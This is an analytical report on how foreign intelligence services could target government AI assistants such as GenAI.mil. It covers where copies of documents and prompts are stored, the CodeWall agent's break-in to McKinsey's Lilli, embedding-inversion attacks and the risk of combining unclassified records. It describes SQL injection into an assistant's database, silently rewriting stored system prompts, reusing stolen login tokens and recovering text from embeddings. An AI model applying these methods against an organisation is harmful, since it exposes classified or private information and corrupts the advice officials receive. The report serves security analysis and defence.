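# Government AI assistants as targets for foreign intelligence services

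## How a government AI assistant handles documents

A government AI assistant answers officials' plain-language questions using their department's own documents. One of the largest is GenAI.mil, which the US Department of Defense opened to its workforce in December 2025 and which about 1.7 million people had used by the following summer. Officials use these assistants to summarise reports, draft letters, look up policy and compare files. To do this well, an assistant needs access to a large share of the department's documents, and it usually keeps a record of what each official asked. A foreign intelligence service would want both. How easily it could get them depends on where copies are stored, which is easiest to see by following one question through the system.

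### The model and the documents

An assistant is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce the words likely to follow whatever text it receives. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The weights of a commercial model such as Google's Gemini initially contain nothing from a ministry's internal files.

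An agency could train the model further on its own files. Just Security's *The Law Already Supports AI in Government* advises against this for now, because data in the weights is hard to audit, delete or control. Everyone who uses the model also draws on the same weights. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the infrastructure company Unstructured, says in German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026) that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". However, German also mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data.

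The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software finds relevant passages in a document collection and gives them to the model with the user's question. The model uses the passages only for that answer, and its weights don't change. A Just Security article urging agencies to adopt RAG quickly describes this as "no memory, no storage, no learning". That is true of the model but describes the whole assistant poorly, because the software around the model keeps several copies of the text.

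### One question, from login to log

Suppose a desk officer in a defence ministry covers a country where the ministry has access to a port. The officer wants to know when the access agreement expires and what the ministry last offered to extend it.

Long before the officer types anything, software converts the ministry's files, including scanned letters and slide decks, into plain text and cuts the text into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. A smaller model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The chunks and embeddings are stored in a searchable index, which engineers often call a vector database. The index is a second copy of the ministry's documents in a new place, and the access rules on the originals don't apply to it unless somebody carries them over. The embeddings also count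 as a copy, because, as Just Security acknowledges, someone who obtained them might partly reconstruct the text.

These collections are large. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) announced in June that GenAI.mil would take over the data of GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents. If each document has 20 pages and each page is split into two chunks, that collection alone contains about two million chunks.

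When the officer logs in, an identity service checks the officer's credentials and passes the result to the assistant. This leaves a record of who logged in, when, and from which machine.

The officer's prompt consists of a question and any attached files. Many assistants save both so that the officer can resume the conversation later. As a result, an assistant may well hold a copy of a document that nobody meant to put in the index.

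To search, the assistant turns the question into an embedding and compares it with those in the index. A common measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers q and d it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q · d is the sum of the products of matching entries and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A score near 1 means closely related and a score near 0 means unrelated. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three will do for an example. Let the question be (0.8, 0.6, 0), a chunk of the port agreement (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a chunk of a catering contract (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the scores are 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the port agreement and 0.36 for the catering contract. The assistant keeps the handful of chunks that score best. The officer's words need not appear in a document for the search to find it, so the officer may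 well receive passages from files whose existence was news to them. The search software may keep its own record of the query.

At this point the assistant also has to leave out whatever the officer has no right to read. Under the need-to-know rule, a person may see a document only if they have the right clearance and their work requires it. German describes enforcing this rule by giving each group its own library. An analyst who works on Iraq gets a library of Iraq documents, so a search for Chinese military technology returns nothing. Another way is to keep one index, label every chunk with the people or roles allowed to see it, and filter each search by those labels. Just Security lists several such schemes, some of which also consider the time of access or the user's location. A shared index is more useful than separate libraries, but it is less safe when something goes wrong, and it depends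 on two million labels being correct.

The assistant combines the surviving chunks, the question and some standing instructions into one long text and sends it to the servers that run the model. The model does not check anyone's clearance, so anything in that text can turn up in the answer. The text stays in the servers' memory while the model works, and whether it stays longer depends on the contract and the configuration. German warns that text sent to an ordinary commercial service could end up in a temporary cache that the provider can see or in later training data. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026), the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT keeps data in its own environment and does not train on it. Some assistants also search the web. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) explains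 that Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its output against Google Search. Such a search sends out a query that the assistant derives from the prompt.

The assistant returns an answer, ideally with links to its sources. The officer checks the dates, pastes two paragraphs into a briefing note and saves the note on a shared drive. If the assistant indexes that drive, the terms of the port agreement will soon be in the index a second time, under the briefing note's permissions, which may be looser than the agreement's.

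The prompt log stores users' questions and uploads, the assistant's answers and often the retrieved chunks. German reports that secure RAG systems often delete questions and answers once a session ends, but GenAI.mil offers persistent chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Just Security recommends that agencies keep audit logs and also "disable unnecessary logging", but doesn't specify which logging is unnecessary. This is hard to decide because a security team needs detailed logs to detect an intruder, and the same logs would be useful to the intruder.

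Connectors and agents make the path longer. A connector lets the assistant read or act in another system, such as email or a file store. With a connector to the officer's mailbox, private correspondence about the port can reach the model and then the log. An agent is an assistant that uses tools to carry out several steps without a person approving each one. It might search the mailbox, open three attachments and draft a reply, and each step can leave its own record.

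### Classification levels and Impact Levels

The United States classifies sensitive information at three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 defines each level by the harm to national security that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure: damage for confidential, serious damage for secret and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. Special access programs further restrict information about particular projects, so even a person with a top secret clearance needs separate approval to see it.

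Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below all of this. Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, describes it as sensitive government information that is not classified but still requires specific safeguards. It can include personnel records, procurement files and export-controlled technical data. Much of a defence department's daily work is at this level.

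Impact Levels are a different scale, which rates the cloud environment (the remote servers and the services on them) by the data it may hold. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, and Level 4 is for CUI. Level 5 is for CUI that needs stronger protection and for unclassified national security systems. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, calls it the highest authorisation for non-public, unclassified data. Level 6 is for secret data. Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), calls Level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

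All the models on GenAI.mil have Level 5 accreditation, which is evidence about the hosting. But whether the assistant might show a chunk to a colleague with no need to know depends on the labels and filters described above.

### GenAI.mil

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its only model. On 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Vincent reports that Anthropic's Claude was also on the original list until the company and the Pentagon fell out over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

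The new models added new places to store text. The Department of War release on ChatGPT Mil describes a product built around chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular tasks. Grok has persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" for institutional knowledge, according to the department's release on that model.

The number of people who use the platform is unclear. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Within two days, the Pentagon's top AI officer gave a figure of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil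 saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures conflict, because the number of people who have ever used the platform cannot be smaller than the number who used it in one week.

The most likely explanation is that the 1.7 million figure was out of date. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave nearly the same number at the start of July. The earlier counts come from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a June report by DefenseScoop (2026) and the GAMECHANGER announcement.

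| Date in 2026 | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | more than 1.2 million | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | over 1.3 million | Department of War |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | DefenseScoop |
| 26 June | over 1.6 million | CDAO |
| 2 July | almost 1.7 million | Kelley |
| 31 August | over 1.7 million | Department of War |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Harper |
| 24 September | more than 2 million in one week | Graham |

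The total rose by half a million in the ten weeks to 2 July, so it is hard to believe that it then stood still for almost twelve weeks, during which two well-known models arrived. At the earlier pace of about 7,000 new users a day, the total would have been near 2.3 million by late September. Even then, 2 million users in one week would mean that almost nine in ten people who had ever used GenAI.mil used it that week. That seems high, so the weekly figure may also come from a looser count, such as one that counts a person once for each model they used. The 1.7 million individuals and the half million heavy users are more reliable figures.

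Other official statements also need careful reading. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a million and a half people "using AI every day". That is three times Mazol's later estimate and looks like the total number of users, not the number of daily users. By May, according to CDO Magazine, 1.3 million users had written 57 million prompts since launch, an average of about 44 each, or two a week. A minority of users probably wrote most of them.

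Officials' accounts of the agents also appear to conflict. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research and engineering directorate, said in April that personnel had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, and by 1 May the department was claiming hundreds of thousands. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted an unnamed official who complained, "I can't build agents". The official also said that GenAI.mil could not work inside an inbox and had no API (an interface through which other software could call it). Both accounts can be true if most of the 100,000 agents are saved instructions and reference files inside the chat window, and the unnamed official meant software that acts across other systems. If so, GenAI.mil was then mainly a very large store of documents and conversations, with few connections to other software.

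It was also unclassified. Classified work with commercial models goes through other systems, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. Ask Sage, whose software uses agencies' own restricted data to answer questions, had 14,000 teams in 27 US agencies as subscribers in April, by German's count. The department wants to do much more classified work with commercial models. In May it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks, though Breaking Defense noted that it gave no dates. Mazol said in September that frontier models would spread to SIPR (the secret network), JWICS (the top secret network) and special access programs.

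### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia started with smaller groups. The UK's Government Digital Service tested Microsoft 365 Copilot with about 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency ran a trial with about 7,600 staff in the first half of that year. Neither figure shows how widely the assistant is used in 2026. Copilot works inside Microsoft's email, calendar and document software and can search what the user already has permission to open. A British official in the trial could therefore have had an assistant that read their mailbox, a feature the American official was still asking for two years later.

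## What an assistant accumulates

After a year of use, an assistant holds its department's documents, a record of what staff asked about them, the files staff uploaded, the instructions they saved for later and often credentials for other systems. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi et al., 2026) lists indexes, embeddings, query logs and generated answers among the places sensitive information can leak from. It is hard to see from outside how much of this builds up inside a government, but a security test of a company's assistant gives a fair idea.

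### The test of McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched its internal assistant, Lilli, in 2023. The firm's more than 43,000 employees can use Lilli to search over 100,000 internal documents, analyse files and chat. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells security testing, used an AI agent to attack Lilli without a login or inside knowledge. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent could read and change the entire live database within two hours. Lilli had more than 200 entry points for other software, and 22 of them did not require a login. One of these had an SQL injection flaw, an old type of error in which a program pastes outside text into a database command. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the agent used $20 worth of AI processing.

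| Holding | CodeWall's count | What the agent could reach, by CodeWall's account |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | the text of the messages, unencrypted |
| Document chunks | 3.68 million | the chunks, with storage paths and file details |
| Files | 728,000 | file names and download links |
| Saved assistants | 384,000 | how staff had set up Lilli for their own tasks |
| Workspaces | 94,000 | how teams had organised their work |
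| User accounts | 57,000 | account records and individual search histories |
| System prompts and model settings | 95 | the text, which the agent could also have changed |

The testers had the names of 728,000 confidential files, but nobody has shown publicly whether the download links to those files would have worked. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) lists the files among the things the agent gained access to, while the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* and the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) describe a list of file names. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves sat in separate storage and were "never at risk". CodeWall mentions the download links, but says its agent stopped trying to open files once it had found the flaws.

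The chunks are document text, so if CodeWall could read them, much of Lilli's knowledge base was exposed even if every original file was safe.

McKinsey said it fixed the flaw within hours and that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had "identified no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or any other unauthorised party. That statement doesn't cover the staff's own messages, and 46.5 million messages between consultants and their assistant very likely contained some client information. McKinsey's and CodeWall's accounts are most consistent if the agent read a few records and counted the rest.

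*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary, makes a similar point. It distinguishes what an intruder could reach from what they opened and what they took, and criticises CodeWall for blurring the three. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so its totals may be database row counts. The commentary also doubts the two-hour figure, since this kind of extraction is usually slow. CodeWall had an obvious interest in a dramatic story, and Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff read and amended the post before publication, and McKinsey's public statement doesn't dispute the totals.

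The count of 46.5 million messages is also believable as a measure of what the database held, though it is little evidence of what CodeWall read. CodeWall puts Lilli's traffic at more than 500,000 prompts a month. Over 30 months that makes 15 million prompts, or 30 million messages if each prompt got one answer, which is the right order of magnitude. The count works out to about 816 messages per account. There are more accounts than employees, presumably because Lilli kept the accounts of people who had left.

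GenAI.mil's users had written 57 million prompts by May 2026. If each prompt received one answer and the platform kept every prompt and answer, it would hold 114 million messages, well over twice Lilli's total.

### Documents, uploads and projects

A foreign service that copied the index of the desk officer's ministry would have the port agreement and the rest of the collection as plain text that it could search by meaning. To find the most sensitive passages, it could sort the chunks by access label and start with those that the fewest people may read. Lilli's chunks came with storage paths and file details, which show where the originals are and may well show which team owns them. The collection can also be more sensitive than any single document in it.

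Uploads are fewer than indexed documents but more current, since people usually upload what they are working on that day. Of the 728,000 files on CodeWall's list, 192,000 were PDFs, 93,000 spreadsheets, 93,000 presentations and 58,000 Word documents. CodeWall called the file names alone sensitive, which seems right. The other side in a negotiation would learn from a file named "Port access, fallback offer, draft 3" that the ministry has a fallback offer, which may be more useful to a negotiator than most of the agreement's text.

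A project is a set of files, instructions and conversations that a user keeps together for one task. It saves an intruder from searching two million chunks for the ones that matter, because the official has already selected the relevant material and has probably written a paragraph explaining the task. Some assistants also have a memory feature that saves short notes about the user, such as their job, current tasks and preferred style, and adds them to later prompts. These notes may be only a few lines long, but they would help an intelligence service approach or impersonate the official.

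### Prompt logs

The prompt log repeats some of this material but adds a dated record of what each person wanted to know. CodeWall says its agent could read individual employees' search histories, "revealing what people were actively working on". In the ministry's case, the log would show that somebody on that desk asked when the port agreement expires and what the last offer was. A reader could infer that talks are coming, that this officer is involved, and that the officer did not know the terms by heart, none of which is in the agreement itself.

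Managers can make the log more complete by requiring staff to use the assistant. Vincent quotes a US official who refuses to see any product that staff have not run through AI at least once. If staff comply, the assistant's records will contain an early draft of everything that office produces.

People may also tell a chatbot things they would not put in a document. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites research that found users often disclose more to conversational software than to humans or questionnaires. The piece predicts that security discipline on GenAI.mil will erode as use becomes routine. This is plausible, but the cited research covers systems that feel anonymous, and GenAI.mil identifies its users. The piece also acknowledges that the rollout has not yet caused a catastrophic breach.

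Companies have exposed chat logs. In early 2026 the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases from Sears Home Services, a US repair business, open on the internet without a password. According to Wharton, they held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. The case shows how such logs can leak, but these were customers' conversations about appliances, so it has little bearing on what officials write.

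### Whether prompts reveal how officers think

In *An Emerging Risk*, Lt. Col. Clay Johnson, an Army strategist who teaches at the US National Defense University, makes a stronger claim for the value of prompt logs. He argues that each prompt contains a fragment of the officer's reasoning, which comes from experience, training and classified knowledge. One fragment matters little, but millions collected over time would form what he calls a "cognitive fingerprint" showing how American leaders approach escalation, logistics, allies and deterrence.

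Johnson compares this to stealing signs in American football, where a team that decodes enough signals learns its opponent's habits as well as individual plays. His military example is a student at a staff college who asks for a 500-word essay on how China would respond to a combined exercise to resupply Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The request shows what the student is worried about, and the follow-up questions show more. Johnson thinks GenAI.mil reduces the danger from officers using commercial chatbots, which they no longer need, but increases another danger by gathering their prompts in one place.

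Parts of this are well supported. People put sensitive material into prompts. Johnson cites Samsung, whose engineers pasted source code and internal notes into ChatGPT in 2023. Assistants keep prompts in bulk, and the Lilli test suggests that outsiders have reached such stores. Almost by definition, logs also show what people are working on.

Johnson offers no direct evidence for the claim that gives the article its title. He cites no case of a foreign service collecting military prompts, and no experiment in which anyone predicted officers' decisions from them. The Samsung leak was about source code, so it doesn't support the claim. He also cites research showing that models can repeat private user inputs from their training data, but this matters only if somebody trains a model on the prompts, and the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT does not train on them.

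The fingerprint may be fainter than Johnson suggests. GenAI.mil's users averaged about two prompts a week in its first months, and many of those prompts must have been about travel claims and performance reviews. His example of a staff college student asking for a 500-word essay is also weak, because the request may reveal the instructor's assignment and the reasoning in the essay is the model's. The officer's thinking shows mainly in which answers they reject and what they ask for next.

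Still, an intelligence service could use a language model to discard the travel claims and sort the rest by office and subject at little cost, so it would not need to read everything. About half a million people use GenAI.mil nearly every day, so some individual records must be long. To test fairly whether logs reveal a way of thinking, researchers could give one group of analysts the prompts that players wrote during a war game, give a second group only published doctrine, and compare how well each group predicted the players' moves. Until someone runs such a test, that claim is conjecture, though the claim that logs reveal current work and gaps in knowledge is well supported.

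### System prompts, saved agents and credentials

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the assistant sends to the model with every question. It specifies what tone to take, which sources to prefer and what to refuse. An intruder who reads it learns what the operators were worried about and which safeguards depend on the model following its instructions. CodeWall says Lilli's 95 configurations covered 12 types of model and included details of how McKinsey had deployed them.

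Being able to change a system prompt is worse. Lilli kept its prompts in the database that the agent could write to, so an intruder could have altered the advice that tens of thousands of consultants received without changing any code. In a defence ministry, a changed instruction might make the assistant leave certain reports out of its summaries. CodeWall says such a change "leaves no log trail". The sceptical commentary calls this too absolute, because the trail depends on whether the operator audits database changes and keeps earlier versions of its prompts. I expect many operators of secure systems do both, but a defender should check.

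Saved agents contain office-level instructions. Many of the Pentagon's 100,000 agents are probably just saved instructions and reference files, each describing how someone does part of their job, such as what goes into a weekly readiness summary and who receives it. Even routine details like these would help a foreign intelligence service forge a convincing request or notice when a routine changes.

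Connector credentials give an assistant access to other systems. When a user links the assistant to a mailbox or file store, that system usually issues a token, a string of characters that proves the user has already logged in. The assistant stores the token and sends it with each request. Anyone who copies a working token may be able to use it to access the same system, within the token's permissions.

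*We don't need to hack your AI Agent* describes how Rehme, Piontek and Marx examined an unnamed large organisation's assistant after reading about Lilli. The operators had left on a debugging feature that revealed an administrator's password. With it, the researchers could read every conversation and uploaded file, change how the assistant behaved, and see live tokens from the organisation's Microsoft identity service. One token allowed them to look up any user's profile, which they confirmed with a single request. The directory contained millions of accounts for current and former staff.

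This second test supports the broad picture from Lilli, and its account is more specific about what the testers opened. But the tokens were for logging people in, and the one the researchers decoded covered profiles, not mail or documents. The test shows that a break-in at the assistant can spread to another system, though how far depends on the permissions granted. In September 2026 GenAI.mil could not reach users' inboxes, so it probably held little access of this kind.

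Even a staff directory would be useful to an intelligence service, but a token for a mailbox would be much more useful because it could give access to correspondence that the assistant had never copied.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who steals an embedding and can run the same embedding model on new text can often work out the original text by guessing. This attack is called embedding inversion. Some operators have treated embeddings as safe to share with outside companies because a list of a thousand numbers means nothing to a person reading it.

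In the earlier three-number example, a chunk of the port agreement had the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). An attacker who has only those numbers tries a sentence about catering, gets the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8), and computes a similarity of 0.48. A sentence about port access gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a similarity of 0.96. This guess is closer, so the attacker adjusts its wording to get closer still. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and two different texts almost never have the same embedding, so a similarity of exactly 1 means the guess is the original.

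In symbols, if φ is the embedding model and e is the stolen embedding, the attacker wants the text

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e),

that is, the text x whose own embedding is most similar to e. There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so the attacker trains a model to guess well.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed how effective this could be. They ran public text through an embedding model to get millions of text-embedding pairs. At 2023 prices, embedding five million short documents with OpenAI's model cost about $35. They trained one language model on the pairs to guess a text from its embedding alone, and a second to improve the guess. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction of the study, the second model receives the target embedding, the embedding of the current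 guess, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It writes a new version, the attacker embeds that, and the cycle repeats.

Most of the accuracy came from the corrections. On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (about 24 words), the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% of the guesses were. Keeping several candidate versions at each round and continuing with the closest raised the share to 92%.

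With OpenAI's embedding model of the time, the method exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens, but only 8% of texts averaging 81 tokens. However, a text can reveal names even when it isn't recovered exactly. In a test on hospital notes in which fake names had replaced the real ones, the method recovered 26% of the notes word for word and 89% of the full names. An intelligence service trying to identify a source would care more about the names than the exact wording.

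In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes applied the same method to newer commercial models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They used 800 texts in each of five categories, and every text was 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly a dozen words. They allowed at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate per round.

| Embedding model | General instructions recovered | Health-related instructions recovered |
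|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |

These rates ignore differences in capital letters and surrounding spaces. GTR-base, the model behind the 92% in the 2023 study, scored much lower here, but the tests differed. Elaasar and Lopes made fewer corrections and tested on text unlike the web passages they had trained on, whereas the 92% came from passages similar to the training data. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that GTR-base has become safer, and a more patient attacker would probably beat the newer figures.

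The high score for health questions may come from stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which are easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, and they did each training run only once. But they showed that the attack also works on current products with modest equipment. Training against the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

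Other researchers have reduced what the attacker needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a method Chen and colleagues published in 2025. ALGEN trains a text generator on public data with the attacker's own embedding model, then learns a simple conversion from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. Zero2Text, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no special training and no leaked pairs of text and embedding. A general language model proposes sentences, and the attacker learns the conversion while testing them. All the methods that *Embedding Inference Attack* compares still need either some leaked pairs or access to the victim's embedding model, which may require only an account if the model is commercial. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes more generally that attackers no longer have to copy the whole target system.

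The added danger depends on what the operator stores. The chunks in a government index may run to a few hundred words, far longer than the passages for which exact recovery works well. In the 2023 tests on unfamiliar text, the overlap between recovered and original words fell to about half for passages of 128 tokens. Titles, short messages and users' questions are much easier to recover, so an assistant that saves the embeddings of questions keeps something close to a second prompt log.

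Inversion is also unnecessary in many systems, because they store each chunk's text next to its embedding. CodeWall, for example, didn't have to invert anything. Inversion matters when an attacker can get the embeddings but not the readable text, for example if an agency encrypts its text but not its embeddings, or sends only the embeddings to an outside search service.

Some defences are useless. One proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling. If the secret number is 5, the port agreement's embedding becomes (3, 4, 0), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives the original (0.6, 0.8, 0). Random noise works better. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value and reduced search quality by only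 about 2%. They presented this as protection against naive attacks, and an attacker who trained on noisy embeddings might do better. They recommended guarding embeddings as carefully as the text, which is the safer policy.

### Secrets in trained weights

If an agency trains a model on its own files, the model's weights become another store of the agency's information. The model mostly picks up general patterns, such as how a readiness report usually reads, but it can also memorise passages and repeat them word for word. Tal Feldman notes in *The Collection Fallacy* that this happens particularly with sequences that occur often or have an unusual form. An operation's code name that recurs through thousands of reports would fit both descriptions.

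Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told German, "Feed it enough, it knows too much," but said an assistant given too little information can't do its job.

The Pentagon is considering training AI models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises a March 2026 MIT Technology Review report that cited a US defence official. The department would place a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre and train it there on classified material, which could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. It planned to try the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery. The plans were still under discussion at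 the time of the report.

Defense Llama, which Feldman describes, is a partial precedent. Scale AI made it by further training Meta's Llama model on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence community guides, and it is already in use on classified networks. But doctrine and guides are much less sensitive than reports from sources, so Defense Llama provides little evidence about the danger of a model memorising such reports.

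Raymond's worry about compartments also applies to the new plan. In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warns that staff who share one of these models could receive information above their clearance.

A foreign service that stole the weights instead would have no list of documents to browse. It would have to ask the model questions and separate memorised facts from plausible inventions, which can be very difficult without something to check the answers against. But it could ask as many questions as it liked, on its own computers, with nobody watching.

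This affects how far an agency can rely on the safeguards that Feldman lists, which are differential privacy (adding noise during training so that no single record has much influence), filters on the model's output, adversarial testing before release, and audit logs. Feldman concedes that none is perfect but thinks that together they make memorisation manageable. That may be right for an agency's own users. After a theft, though, the filters and logs remain on the agency's servers, and only what the agency did before or during training still protects the data.

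Feldman's main argument is about law. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, and guidelines that the Attorney General approves for each agency regulate how US intelligence agencies collect, keep, share and search information about Americans. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence applied these rules to AI models. Under its interim guidance, an agency that buys a model has not "collected" the training data if it can't access that data in its original form. If the agency then trains the model further on information that the rules cover, all the rules apply.

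Feldman argues that they can't apply sensibly, because they assume separate records that somebody can find and delete. The Defense Department's guidelines provide three examples:

- **Keeping data.** The department may keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. If one document in the training set has to go, there is no reliable way to remove its influence from billions of weights, so the agency might have to discard the model.
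- **Sharing it.** The rules limit who may receive the information and how much. But nobody can hand over part of a model's weights, so on a strict reading every user would need the right to see the entire training set.
- **Searching it.** Staff must justify certain searches in writing. The guidance suggests that every prompt to the trained model may count as such a search, although the model looks up no record.

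Feldman expects cautious agencies to respond by buying commercial models they can't inspect, or by using RAG, where the old rules still work. Feldman recommended RAG in the earlier Just Security article but now calls it a constrained substitute for a model trained on the agency's own data. Feldman proposes judging a model by what users can get out of it and creating a legal safe harbour for models that pass memorisation tests.

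This is a persuasive criticism of the rules but a less persuasive case for training on secrets, because the rules fail for the same reasons that make weights hard to secure. Suppose a ministry learns that a source is in danger and wants the source's name out of its systems that afternoon. It can delete the name from a database and an index if it knows where all the copies are. If a model was trained on the name, the ministry would have to take the model out of service and probably retrain it from an earlier version. Feldman's safe harbour also depends on tests that search for memorised text, and a test may find none only because it used the wrong prompts. For a model trained on intelligence reports, it seems wiser to give the weights the same classification and short list of users as the most sensitive report in the training set, even though that defeats much of the purpose of training a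 shared model.

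## How combining records makes them more sensitive

Some records an assistant gathers reveal little individually but expose a secret when somebody reads them together. Security officials call this "compilation".

### Four harmless records

Suppose the ministry with the port agreement is secretly planning to send a helicopter squadron to that port. Its files contain four unclassified records, which four offices wrote for ordinary reasons:

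- A travel claim shows that Major Lind spent three nights near the port in February.
- A parts order asks for sand filters for 4 Squadron's twelve helicopters by 20 May.
- A leave calendar lists the 180 members of 4 Squadron, including Major Lind, and allows none of them any leave from 1 June to 30 September.
- A catering contract adds 180 places to the canteen at the port from 1 June to 30 September.

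Each record has an innocent explanation. For example, squadrons cancel leave for inspections, and the canteen might be expecting a construction crew. Some pairs of records are harder to explain innocently.

| Records combined | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|
| Travel claim and leave calendar | Major Lind belongs to 4 Squadron, so the squadron has had somebody at the port |
| Travel claim and parts order | Very little: the port is dusty, but so are many other places |
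| Travel claim and catering contract | The major may have gone to arrange for the extra people |
| Parts order and leave calendar | 4 Squadron is preparing to fly somewhere dusty in June |
| Parts order and catering contract | The filters arrive shortly before the extra people, who may be aircrew |
| Leave calendar and catering contract | The headcount and dates match, so the extra people are probably 4 Squadron |

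A reader with all four records could conclude that 4 Squadron will take twelve helicopters and 180 people to the port on 1 June and stay for four months, though none of the records mentions a deployment.

A rough calculation shows how weak clues add up. Say an outside analyst starts with a 1% chance that the squadron will go to the port this summer, which is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each record: how much likelier that record would be with a deployment planned than without one. Let the ratios be 5 for the travel claim, 4 for the parts order, 5 for the leave calendar and 10 for the catering contract. The catering contract alone moves the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. All four records give

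(1/99) × 5 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 1000/99,

which is a probability of about 91%.

These ratios are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the records are linked only through the deployment. If an inspection would explain both the cancelled leave and the new filters, those two records should count as one clue. With a ratio of 5 for the pair, the probability falls to about 72%.

Before the ministry had an assistant, a person would have needed access to four offices' files and a reason to compare them. Now a search for the port would probably return the travel claim and the catering contract. An agent could then search for Major Lind and the June dates and find the other two records. The official who asked might not have suspected anything.

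### The US rule on compilations

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. The rule is older than AI assistants. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the same wording from the previous order in a post about the Navy telling its classifiers to watch for compilations.

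The helicopter deployment passes the second test, because no single record reveals it. Whether it passes the first depends on the harm disclosure could do. An official could easily describe the harm if the squadron were flying into a crisis, but would struggle to if it were going for routine training.

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) contains the detailed instructions. Under this manual, an original classification authority, a senior official with written permission to classify information for the first time, makes the decision. That official must record it in a security classification guide, which lists what is classified in a programme, at what level and for how long. Other staff then apply the guide to the documents they write. The manual also covers combinations of already classified items, which may be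 classified at a higher level than the items themselves.

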